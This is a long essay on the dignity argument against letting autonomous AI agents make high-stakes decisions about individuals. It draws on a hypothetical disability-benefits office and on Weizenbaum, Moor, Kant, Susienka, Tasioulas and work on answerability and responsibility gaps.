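# Decisions that must stay with humans: the dignity argument against autonomous AI agents

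## What it means to say a decision may not be left to a machine

The dignity argument against autonomous AI agents holds that a human being must make certain decisions about a person, even when a machine would make them more accurately. These decisions settle something that matters a great deal to one individual, such as a prison sentence, a psychiatric diagnosis or the loss of an income. Most defenders appeal to dignity, meaning the equal worth of every person, which forbids treating anyone merely as an object or a means. They disagree about what dignity requires, and some rely more on the need for a human who can answer for the decision. Computer scientists, philosophers, churches and legislators have all proposed versions of the view, and a few are law.

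On this view, a decision is non-delegable if a human must make it no matter how accurate a machine would be. Delegating a decision means giving someone or something else the power to make it, which is different from the ability to make it. The philosopher James Moor applied this distinction to computers in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). In his example, many people may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only the person who was elected has the power. Accuracy tests measure a machine's ability, while the dignity argument is about the separate choice of whether to give it the power.

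AI agents make the choice a practical one. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a database or a payment system, while humans approve few or none of the steps.

### A benefits office

Suppose an office reviews 10,000 disability benefits a year, and each review ends with the benefit continuing, changing or stopping. Caseworkers get 12% of the reviews wrong, affecting 1,200 people a year. An AI agent tried on the same work gets 7% wrong, affecting 700. Suppose also that the agent's mistakes are no more serious than the caseworkers' and fall no more heavily on any one group, and that the agent gives every claimant its reasons in plain language. If a woman whose benefit is due for review asks for a caseworker, does she have the right to insist on one?

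The usual complaints about machine decisions give her little help. She cannot complain of error, because the caseworkers make more errors. Bias is no better a complaint. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that some scholars argue AI is biased but less so than people, though it also warns against the false air of objectivity around such systems. The scholars will be right about some systems and wrong about others, but where they are right, anyone who objects to bias has a reason to prefer the machine.

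A system can be accurate and still give no reasons, so people can still object to its opacity after its accuracy improves. That objection no longer applies once the system gives good reasons, which is also an improvement in the machine. Moor could already cite MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its conclusions to a physician. (In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.) Someone may doubt that a machine's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision, but that is also a doubt about how good the machine is.

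The claimant needs an accuracy-independent objection, one that would remain if the machine made fewer errors than people. To test whether she has one, we can assume every improvement to the machine that engineers could plausibly make and see whether any of her complaint remains. Proponents of the dignity argument claim that some of it does. But that remaining objection may still matter less than 500 wrong decisions a year, and much of the dispute over the dignity argument is about how to weigh the two.

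An office may have a human somewhere in the process without having accepted such an objection. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a system that declines to decide when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person, who may be able to take other information into account. The designers want the system to perform well on the cases it keeps and to pass on few, because human effort is scarce. This is a sensible way to reduce mistakes, but the caseworker sees only the files on which the system has low confidence, so a claimant with an easy file would never get a human decision. If she is owed one for reasons unconnected with accuracy, she is owed it however easy her file is.

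### Four strengths of the claim

People who say that a machine may not decide can mean any of at least four rules, which treat the claimant differently.

| Strength | Rule | What happens to a claimant who wants a caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Never | A machine may not make this decision. | She gets one. So does everyone else, including claimants who would prefer the agent. |
| Not by default | A human decides, unless a stated exception (a statute, for instance) lets the machine do so. | She gets one, unless an exception covers her benefit. |
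| By agreement | A machine may decide if the person concerned agrees. | She gets one by refusing the agent. |
| With an appeal | A machine may decide if a human hears the appeal. | She gets one only after the agent has decided, and only if she appeals. |

Only "never" makes the decision fully non-delegable. It is also the most burdensome rule, since caseworkers still do all 10,000 reviews and the 1,200 mistakes remain. The appeal rule is the least burdensome, but it depends on the claimant, and somebody too ill or too discouraged to appeal never reaches a human. The two rules in between are hard to rank. A legislature could write an exception to "not by default" without the claimant's consent, while under "by agreement" only she can allow the machine to decide, so "by agreement" may be stricter in this respect even though it sounds weaker.

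Legal texts tend to mix the four. France's data-protection law of 1978 comes close to "never". Its original wording, quoted in *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018), says that no decision with legal effects for a person may rest solely on automated processing meant to profile that person or assess aspects of their personality. The word "solely" allows a machine-made profile to contribute so long as something else does too, and *Can everyday AI be ethical* observes that the rule did not stop profiling from spreading. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, is a default rule. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes it as a prohibition in principle on certain fully automated decisions with far-reaching effects. The prohibition has exceptions, and in some circumstances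 people can require the organisation to have an employee reconsider the decision, which is close to the appeal rule.

How strong the claim is should depend on the reason given for it, though writers do not always match the two. Someone who thinks a machine wrongs the claimant merely by judging her should find an appeal too late, because the wrong has already happened when she files it. If the problem is that nobody answers for the decision, an official who truly reconsiders the case on appeal might be enough. A defender who says that human judgement is owed to the claimant has to explain why she may not waive it, or accept the agreement rule.

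### Weizenbaum's version, and an early reply

The best-known early statement of the claim comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose family had fled Nazi Germany. In the 1960s he built ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by matching patterns in what the user wrote. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements back into questions. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts that he was disturbed when colleagues asked for privacy while they confided in the program and psychiatrists began to suggest using such programs with real patients.

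In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepts that an automatic pilot is an appropriate thing to build. He also accepts that engineers could build a system to interview patients at a psychiatric clinic and write up their profiles, but he treats whether anyone ought to hand over that work as a separate question. He argues that computers should not replace humans in some functions, and that this has "nothing to do with what computers can or cannot be made to do". *The Limits of Computation* (David Berry, 2023) quotes a passage in which he concedes that computers may sometimes reach correct judicial and psychiatric decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

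John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and took it to claim, among other things, that computers could not reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. He agreed that it was "genuinely a main point" that there are tasks computers should not do. McCarthy saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm the cure does. He feared that a patient treated by a computer would necessarily come to see himself as a mere object.

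This objection is accuracy-independent, since it applies even if the machine "cures" the patient. It still depends on some evidence, though, because the claim that machine therapy changes how patients see themselves is a prediction researchers could test. Weizenbaum offered it as a belief and a fear, with an analogy to surgeons who come to see everyone as something to cut and sew.

Weizenbaum's book also contains a second argument, which is weaker for this purpose. Berry (2024) gives the passage at greater length in *Judging Computation*. Weizenbaum concludes there that since nobody now has a way of making computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The repeated "now" limits the prohibition to as long as the shortcoming lasts, so a wise computer could be given those tasks. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, reads him as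 making the shortcoming permanent. On this reading, computers can decide, which is calculation, but they cannot choose, which takes judgement, and they will always lack compassion and wisdom. Even then, his objection is to something the machine lacks.

Readers at the time noticed the slide from a technical objection to a moral one. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, a sympathetic note from inside the MIT AI laboratory, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) accepted that an enormous cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from human beings, and that a judge or psychiatrist needs to share a good deal of culture with the people who come before them. But he said this would make a computer unsuitable for the role "as a technical judgment", not a moral one. The objection would therefore no longer apply if the gulf were closed.

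Moor also found it unclear whether Weizenbaum's unacceptable "bases" meant the computer's inner workings or the justifications it could offer, and he argued that Weizenbaum had not shown that humans must reject either. He thought an informed outsider could be competent. A doctor from abroad may make better medical decisions than anyone in the village, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at treating infections. Moor then questioned the rule that computers should never make a decision humans cannot override. If computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and the accident rate rose sharply whenever a human took back the wheel, he argued, there would be a persuasive moral case for removing the override. He thought society should treat computer decision-making as an instrument and ask in each situation whether it serves human values better than the alternative.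 His one exception was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values.

Moor's reply is strong against the claim that computers must be incompetent judges, but it is less clear that it answers the dignity argument. A defender of that argument could say that human judgement is itself one of the things people value, so Moor would have to count it under his own method. He would presumably ask how much it matters compared with the lives saved. His driving example also favours his case, because a car that brakes is not passing judgement on anybody.

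### What changes when the machine is an agent

In 1976 the idea of a computer deciding a psychiatric case was largely speculative. The software that offices adopted later usually just returned a score, which an official read before choosing whether to act. Moor distinguished a narrow sense of making a decision, which is selecting a course of action, from a broad sense that includes the investigation and evaluation leading up to it. Scoring software took over part of the investigation, but the official still selected the course of action.

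An agent in the benefits office can handle the whole case: it can request the medical records, compare them with the rules, conclude that the claimant no longer qualifies, write to tell her so and stop the payment. With a scoring program, the payment continued if the official was busy or uneasy and did nothing, whereas an agent stops it unless someone intervenes. The decision is also harder to locate, because the agent has already chosen which records to request and whether to treat a missing form as a refusal to cooperate before it reaches its conclusion. A rule that reserves only the final step for a caseworker leaves those earlier choices to the machine.

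The agent's accuracy does not force any of this on the office. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from capability. It sets out five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A highly capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action. The office could therefore keep the 7% agent and have it propose decisions to caseworkers. But the user in this scheme is whoever asks for the agent's services, which here is the office. The scale measures how much control the office has kept, and the claimant may still not know whether anyone has looked at her case.

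The dignity argument is easily confused with a better-known argument against autonomous agents, which rests mainly on risk. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make that argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, collected descriptions of agents from products, surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the claims under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how the benefits and risks under each change as a system gains autonomy. They conclude that risks increase as people cede more control, and that the safety risks are the gravest. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks. Their conclusions come from reasoning about foreseeable harms, and they did not measure how often those harms occur.

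Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion also covers different machines from the dignity argument. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond the limits its developers set. The benefits agent works with a fixed set of tools, so it would count on their scale as a "multi-step agent", one level below, and their conclusion would not rule it out. The dignity argument could rule it out, along with a far simpler program that stops a payment whenever a score crosses a threshold, because both leave the claimant without a human judge. Better safety engineering would weaken the case from risk, but a defender of the dignity argument could accept a perfectly safe agent in the benefits office and still say that the claimant may ask for a caseworker. It is a separate question whether that defender would object to building agents at all, or only to giving them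 the claimant's case.

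## The argument from respect for the person being judged

The most direct argument for a human decision is that the claimant in the benefits office deserves respect as a person, which a machine cannot give. On this argument, the office wrongs her by giving her case to the agent, even if the agent decides it correctly. The idea draws on Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, German constitutional law and a distinction the philosopher Stephen Darwall made in 1977.

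### Persons, objects and two kinds of respect

Kant held that everything has either a price, in which case something equivalent can replace it, or a dignity, in which case nothing can. Hanna and Kazim (2021) quote the passage in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*. Persons have dignity because they are capable of morality, so Kant tells us to treat another person "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" means that a patient may use her doctor as a means of getting well, so long as she also treats him as someone with purposes of his own.

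Some Kantian philosophers test whether one person is using another merely as a means by asking whether the second person could agree to the treatment. *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) describes versions of this test by Christine Korsgaard and Peter Schaber. Coercion and deception fail it because the victim gets no chance to choose. The benefits agent does not clearly fail it, because a claimant who knew that the agent makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers could reasonably agree to let it decide. Under Kant's principle, she therefore has a good complaint if the office hides the agent from her, or perhaps if it gives her no choice. A defender of the dignity argument needs a further reason why a machine may not decide even when she agrees.

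Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made a similar idea law through what is known as the object formula, which says that the state may not make a human being a mere object of its action. Orwat cites a 1969 ruling on a household survey, in which the court said that compulsorily cataloguing someone's entire personality would treat that person as a thing that can be inventoried. The court later added a "subject formula", which forbids treatment that fundamentally calls into question someone's status as a subject by failing to respect the value they have for their own sake.

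Lawyers disagree about what the formula means for automated decisions. Ulrich Dammann and Spiros Simitis applied this reasoning to the European Union's 1995 data-protection directive, which restricted such decisions. They thought that assessing someone's personality only by computer, from stored data, ignores her individuality and degrades her to an object of computer operations. Orwat contrasts this view with a 2017 paper by Mario Martini and David Nink, who argue that data analysis by itself does not have that effect, and that the person's status as a subject suffers only when the procedure harms her and leaves her no adequate way to defend herself. The claimant needs a human in the decision from the start if Dammann and Simitis are right, whereas on Martini and Nink's view she needs notice, an explanation and a chance to give her side and have the decision reviewed, which is close to the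 appeal rule.

Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) distinguishes appraisal respect from the more basic recognition respect. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements, and people deserve it in different amounts. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person, and everyone has an equal claim to it. A judge who thinks very little of a man convicted of fraud still has to hear him out. Mordacci's *A Short History and Theory of Respect* prefers to contrast hierarchical with egalitarian respect, and credits the Enlightenment, above all Kant, with the decisive shift towards the egalitarian sense. Darwall's idea is useful to the dignity argument because recognition respect concerns how someone deliberates, so a decision can have the right outcome and still lack it.

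### Susienka's argument

The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, builds on Darwall. She is concerned with high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, as a doctor has to a patient and a judge to a defendant. Her main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a doctor or a judge makes a high-stakes decision about someone, that person has a claim to recognition respect.
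2. Recognition respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision.
3. An AI system cannot bear that weight.
4. Therefore, handing the decision to an AI system degrades the person, even when the system reaches the conclusion that human experts would have reached.

To bear the moral weight of a judgement, someone has to do more than sign it. She has to endorse it for this particular person, knowing what it will do to that person's life, and communicate it to them. Susienka expects this to be hard, and thinks a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". A doctor who passes on an AI system's conclusion without endorsing it has only reported it. This objection differs from the worry about responsibility gaps, where no human can fairly be held responsible for a harm or decision because a machine produced it. In Susienka's cases everyone knows who the doctor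 or judge is, but that person has not borne the moral weight of the decision, even when nobody has made a mistake.

In support of premise 3, she argues that AI systems have no self-consciousness, emotions or human body, though she grants that they are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. They also do not share the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion in a human judge, who could one day be a defendant or a patient herself.

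Premise 2 is easier to doubt. Darwall's idea requires people to give proper weight to a person's standing, but it does not obviously require them to do so again in every case. A legislature can set a pension age with equal concern for all citizens, and the pension office can then pay everybody who reaches it without considering them individually. Few pensioners would call this degrading. The designers of the benefits agent could likewise claim they took the claimants' standing seriously when they built it.

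Susienka's account of how people build such systems suggests an answer. A bank may design its credit system to avoid risky borrowers, accepting that it will also turn away some people who would have repaid. Whoever chooses the cut-off makes a moral decision about a class of borrowers, but none of the designers considers the individual applicant. A pension age can be applied without judging the pensioner, whereas somebody has to judge whether a particular woman is too ill to work. This answer deals with fixed rules, but it limits the argument to decisions that require a judgement about an individual. The argument therefore gives no grounds for complaint to someone who loses her income under a fixed rule.

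The benefits claimant fits the argument less well than a patient does. A caseworker has duties to her, but he may handle her file once and never meet her. Susienka expects that the decisions needing protection will be those about liberty, health and relationships, and she wants public deliberation to settle the boundary. She defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, but concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option. She would also let people have an AI judge if they want one, for instance because human judges have been biased against them. This puts her closest to the "by agreement" rule.

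### What the people who delegate lose

Susienka's second argument concerns the dignity of the people who hand decisions over. A judge who sentences a defendant in person must face what the law does to him, and this keeps open the question of whether the punishment is decent. Susienka borrows the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's point that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Juries have refused to convict under laws they thought unjust, and some Americans disobeyed the Fugitive Slave Act. An AI system could decide cases as judges would under current law without anyone asking whether the law should change. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she fears that citizens will lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society and let the capacities it needs decay.

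This argument could explain why a claimant may not simply waive a human decision. If the loss falls on judges and citizens, the claimant's consent does not settle the matter, although Susienka does not draw that conclusion. The argument depends on a prediction about how people change over time. Susienka gives reasons for this prediction but no measurements. The argument would also allow a compromise: if human judgement needs practice, caseworkers could decide one review in five and leave the rest to the agent. A claimant whose file went to the agent would then have no special complaint.

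### Judging a person as one of a kind

Another objection concerns how a machine reaches its conclusion. Susienka writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me." Orwat makes a similar point about the word "prediction". A system usually assigns a person a category or score, often built from data about groups that do not include her, rather than examining her individually to work out what she will do.

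Human judges generalise too. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people with the claimant's condition were fit to work within a year. If the agent stops her payment for that reason, it has judged her by the group. A caseworker who stops it because people with her condition usually recover has done the same, probably from fewer cases and a less reliable memory. Evidence about groups can still be useful in an individual case, as it is to a patient who learns that 90% of people recover. Susienka goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If evidence about groups were worthless, so would be a doctor's experience with earlier patients. Orwat accepts that generalising is a moral problem whether a human or an algorithm does it.

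The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has a more careful account, which Orwat sets out. To treat someone as an individual, a decision-maker must give appropriate weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and must not disparage her capacity to make her own choices. Suppose the claimant left a job because it was making her condition worse, and her file contains a letter explaining this. Ignoring the letter would break the first condition. Assuming she will miss her appointments because people like her often do might break the second. A hurried caseworker could do both of these things, which an agent that gives the letter proper weight might avoid.

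The individuality argument can still hold regardless of accuracy. Susienka objects to being judged by her postcode or her parents' actions, and she could object even if that information made the prediction more accurate. But an office can meet this objection by forbidding the agent to use such information, without bringing in a human. Orwat thinks human decision-makers may be necessary to gather further information and weigh the particular situation, which is a claim about what machines do badly. An agent would need to know more about the claimant to take account of how she has lived, and Orwat sees a danger that collecting this information could produce the kind of catalogue the German court warned against in 1969. He thinks people should control the data and profiles themselves.

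### Whether a machine can make a moral judgement

Premise 3 would be secure if machines could never make moral judgements. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argued that they cannot in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, because they wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a critical commentary on their paper, they reason that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could write that judgement down as a complete set of principles, which people cannot do.

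Purves and colleagues rely on philosophers such as John McDowell to support their claim that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules. McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgement requires. It might be moral imagination, experiences with a particular felt character, the ability to see certain facts as moral considerations, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's views of particular cases until they fit together. They hold that a robot could have none of these.

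The argument is weakest where it assumes that a machine needs a complete set of principles. *Should we stop killer robots* points out that machine learning lets a system infer patterns from many examples, without a programmer listing the principles, and that an emulation of a human brain might not need such a list either. Developers now train most advanced AI systems on examples, so the argument fits them poorly. These systems may still lack moral imagination or experience, but that claim needs a separate argument.

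Purves and colleagues have a second objection, which is closer to the argument from respect. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, they argue that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans, because they could not act for the right reasons. The commentary on their paper tests the general idea by comparing a soldier who picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time with a machine that does so 5% of the time. The soldier understands why some targets are wrong and the machine does not, yet it is hard to prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh their objection. The benefits office faces the same choice, but with a smaller gap between the error rates.

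In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on rules. He imagines Adam, who must decide whether doctors should go on treating his father, who is in a coma. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it suggests and sleeps easily. Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish and shallow, because a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. Nobody would say the same of a man who used an app to work out his mortgage payments, since anyone could do that calculation for him.

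The example is persuasive partly because Adam is the man's son. Any of several caseworkers could take the claimant's file, and she would not normally mind which. Sparrow's point therefore supports Susienka's argument more strongly for a family doctor than for an official. Adam also fails to take his decision seriously, which he could have done while still listening to the app.

### Three objections

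The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003) that appeals to dignity either restate more precise ideas, such as respect for autonomy, or add nothing. The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), adding that people readily trade dignity for health, for example when they agree to an undignified medical examination. This objection threatens premise 1, because if nobody can say what dignity requires, we can't tell which decisions call for recognition. It also threatens the conclusion that delegation "degrades" someone.

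Hanna and Kazim try to refute the sceptic by asking whether he could rationally consent to being beheaded merely for his skin colour or his beliefs. Any good reason for refusing, they say, appeals to his own dignity. But he could say that he wants to live and that nobody may kill him without his agreement, which is an appeal to autonomy, as Macklin would expect. Orwat's better reply is that courts have made dignity more definite by applying it to particular cases, such as the census and secret surveillance of private life. Still, Dammann and Simitis disagree with Martini and Nink about automated decisions, which shows that the object formula remains unclear in the cases where the claimant needs it.

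Susienka's argument can be made without the word "dignity", because recognition respect has its own definition, but the objection still somewhat weakens it. She leaves the list of protected decisions to public deliberation, so the benefits office cannot tell from her theory whether its reviews are protected. And if Macklin is right that dignity is just autonomy, the claimant has a right to refuse the agent but no reason to stop other people from choosing it.

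A caseworker may be bored, rushed or contemptuous, and then he gives the claimant no recognition either. This objection challenges the assumption that a claimant judged by a human will receive recognition. It is compatible with all three premises, and premise 2 explains what the caseworker has done wrong. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) makes a parallel argument about soldiers. It concludes that, because real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons, weapons that cannot act for a wrong reason are morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. A claimant whom caseworkers have treated with contempt before might well prefer the agent for the same reason.

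A defender can answer that the indifferent caseworker is failing in a duty he could meet. The claimant can ask him to look again, and his manager can insist on it, whereas the agent has no capacity for concern that they could appeal to. This difference is real, but it gives the claimant only a chance of recognition. The value of that chance depends on whether caseworkers have the time and willingness to consider each person, and on how attentive human reviewers of machine decisions are. An office that gives them a few minutes per file loses most of what the argument was meant to protect, even though a human is still involved.

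The last objection is that a future AI system might be able to recognise persons, which would make premise 3 false. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and that none of these abilities requires conscious experience. Semler does not claim that existing AI systems have all four abilities, but if the argument is sound, a lack of conscious experience would not by itself prevent a machine from being a moral agent.

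The argument depends heavily on what respect is. In *The Phenomenology of Kantian Respect for Persons*, Kriegel and Timmons distinguish the role respect plays in a person's thinking from what respect feels like, and note that analytic philosophers have written almost entirely about the role. If playing that role is enough for respect, a machine that gave the claimant's standing its proper weight would respect her. Susienka's talk of bearing a weight suggests that the feeling matters too.

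Even if a machine could bear the weight, Susienka doubts that people should pass it to an agent without the obligations humans have to one another. But people can acquire obligations by taking on a role. Moor's doctor from abroad acquires them when she accepts a patient in the village, and a defender of Susienka's argument would have to explain why an equally capable machine could not. Shared vulnerability is a better reason to require a human, since the doctor can fall ill and the machine cannot. Still, it is not clear why a patient should need a doctor who can fall ill, if the doctor understands what illness means to the patient.

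If a machine could recognise persons, much of the claimant's complaint would no longer apply. Susienka's worry about the people who delegate would remain, and could grow, because people would have less reason to practise moral judgement as machines got better at it.

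## The argument that someone must be able to answer for the decision

A claimant who loses her benefit may want to ask somebody why it happened, tell that person where they went wrong and get a reply, even if she doesn't care how the decision-maker regarded her. Defenders of the answerability argument hold that she has a right to this and that an AI agent cannot provide it. Their demand is more concrete than the demand for respect, because a claimant can usually tell whether anyone has replied to her. It may also be easier to meet, and some critics think an office can meet it without having a human decide every case.

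### Explaining, paying and answering

Suppose a woman misses a medical assessment because she is in hospital, and the agent stops her payment for missing it. The office could explain how this happened: the agent found no record that she attended and treated her absence as a refusal to cooperate. Liability determines who pays for the mistake, and the office could repay her without telling her anything. Answerability means being open to a demand for one's reasons, and able to give, defend or revise them. Someone is answerable to the woman only if they must respond when she says that a stay in hospital should not count against her. A legal right to an explanation would not by itself get her that response.

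The philosopher David Shoemaker divides responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses her character or commitments. She is answerable for it if others can ask why she did that rather than something else. According to *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant 2024), this requires her to give her "reasons and justifications". She is accountable if others may hold the action against her, for instance by resenting or punishing her. A caseworker who stops a payment for a reason he honestly thought was good is answerable for it even if the claimant has no grounds for anger, so the argument doesn't depend on having someone to blame.

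### A moral address, step by step

Moral address means speaking to someone as a person who can understand a moral claim and respond to it. Darwall analysed it in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), three decades after he defined recognition respect. One of his examples is a man with somebody standing on his foot. The man can point out that he is in pain, which gives anybody nearby a reason to help. He can also demand that the other person move, and then he assumes that he has the authority to demand it and that the other person can accept the demand and act on it. The claimant is making a demand too. With a caseworker, it might go as follows:

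1. She objects that he should not have treated a stay in hospital as a refusal to cooperate.
2. He accepts that she may demand an answer and that he owes her one.
3. He takes her objection as a reason and asks himself whether his decision was right.
4. He defends the decision, revises it or apologises.
5. He stands by his reply. If he has told her that being in hospital is a good excuse, she can hold him to it next year.

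An agent can do much of this. It can read her message, check the hospital's records, restore the payment and write an apology, perhaps within a minute. Defenders of the argument say that the agent fails at step 2, because it treats her message as new information about the case but does not recognise her as someone with the authority to demand an answer, and it has no obligation to give her one. Its response may be useful to her, but on this view it doesn't count as answering her. A claimant whose payment the agent was right to stop also has no one to address, so the failure doesn't depend on whether the decision was accurate.

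If an AI agent restores a claimant's payment in a minute, she may feel she has lost very little by not dealing with a person. She loses more if the agent refuses, because she may want to argue that the rule itself is unfair to people with her condition. A caseworker she persuades can use his discretion or take the matter to his manager. The office could program the agent to pass such complaints to its staff, but then a person would be answering her.

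### Tasioulas on judges

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, gives a detailed version of the argument. He considers AI systems that would replace appeal judges, and he tests them against the rule of law because it is the value they seem most likely to serve. An algorithm would treat identical cases identically, whereas human judges can be tired or prejudiced and often differ from one another. In one study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

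The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Under this test, the AI's stated reasons must support its ruling but need not have produced it. Tasioulas replies that the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their desires, weigh the reasons for and against an action and decide accordingly. People plan their lives around published laws, so they have an interest in officials reaching decisions because of those laws. A decision that merely happens to match the law does not satisfy that interest. Tasioulas thinks a justification that played no part in the decision may be "fool's gold".

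This objection is still about explanation, and a better machine could meet it. An older expert system applies rules that its designers wrote down, so the legal reasons may really produce its ruling. Tasioulas argues that such a system would still not be answerable for the ruling. A human judge commits herself to the law, to deciding cases in line with it, and to each decision as what the law requires. She could have refused any of these commitments, so she can take responsibility for the decision. He thinks a machine cannot commit itself to anything in this sense.

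He also claims that being judged by an answerable person is valuable in itself, because a litigant can value it even while thinking the decision is badly wrong. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human to an algorithm even though they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Her report is evidence that some people want a human judge, but it doesn't show whether they are right to want one.

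His last point concerns reciprocity. A citizen works out what the law requires of her and acts on it, and an official later works out what the same law requires and decides her case. Both use the same capacity, and both must answer to the law. In a trial the parties make their arguments, and the judge's reasons can show that she considered them. If a machine lacks rational autonomy and decides the case instead, only the citizen uses this capacity and answers to the law.

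Tasioulas accepts that gains in consistency and efficiency may outweigh these values, and he wants people to judge each proposal separately. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview about his work on the right to a human decision, he calls the claim that AI systems could yield better outcomes "a massive 'if' at this point". The benefits office example assumes that AI does yield better outcomes, and his theory does not establish how much weight answerability should have against 500 wrong decisions a year.

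His account of why machines cannot commit themselves also leaves open whether some future ones could. It covers current systems and the more general intelligence that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates, which would pursue whatever goal people gave it without asking whether the goal was worthwhile. He wonders in a footnote why a truly superintelligent system would not recognise objective values. If one did, and could refuse a goal because of them, his reason for denying that it can answer for a decision would be much weaker.

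### Judges who could stand in the claimant's place

For Tasioulas, the official and the citizen share a capacity to reason. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy they should also share the risk of being judged, so that the two could in principle change places. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror may one day be a defendant, which gives her verdict what they call a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic and makes it part of how a community governs itself.

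In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that this requirement would hold even if machines became better than people "in every utilitarian sense". They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy is essential to a humane legal system and cannot be automated, even in principle.

The benefits office fits this idea quite well, because a caseworker can also become too ill to work and would then want somebody to answer his objections. That gives him a reason to take the claimant's objections seriously. But the requirement is too strict if taken literally. A citizen who works as an immigration judge does not risk deportation, yet she can still listen to and answer an asylum seeker's objection. It may be enough that she lives under the same legal system, though that is a much weaker form of reciprocity.

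Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, and that a society with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. If the purpose is to stop people from imposing burdens they will never bear, legislators who live under the rules that AI judges apply have some reason to keep those rules bearable. This reply is less persuasive about mercy, because legislators cannot foresee every case that calls for it.

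### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, was more concerned with harms for which no human can fairly be held responsible, and he named these responsibility gaps. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose otherwise. The manufacturer of an ordinary product passes control to the user along with the instructions. The user is therefore responsible if a candle burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

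Machines that learn while they operate break this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Nobody in the building chose the delay either. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for its actions, and he thinks society is unlikely to give these machines up.

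He considers having a human expert check every output, but rejects this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because the system is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. The benefits office already employs caseworkers, so it could have them check at least some decisions.

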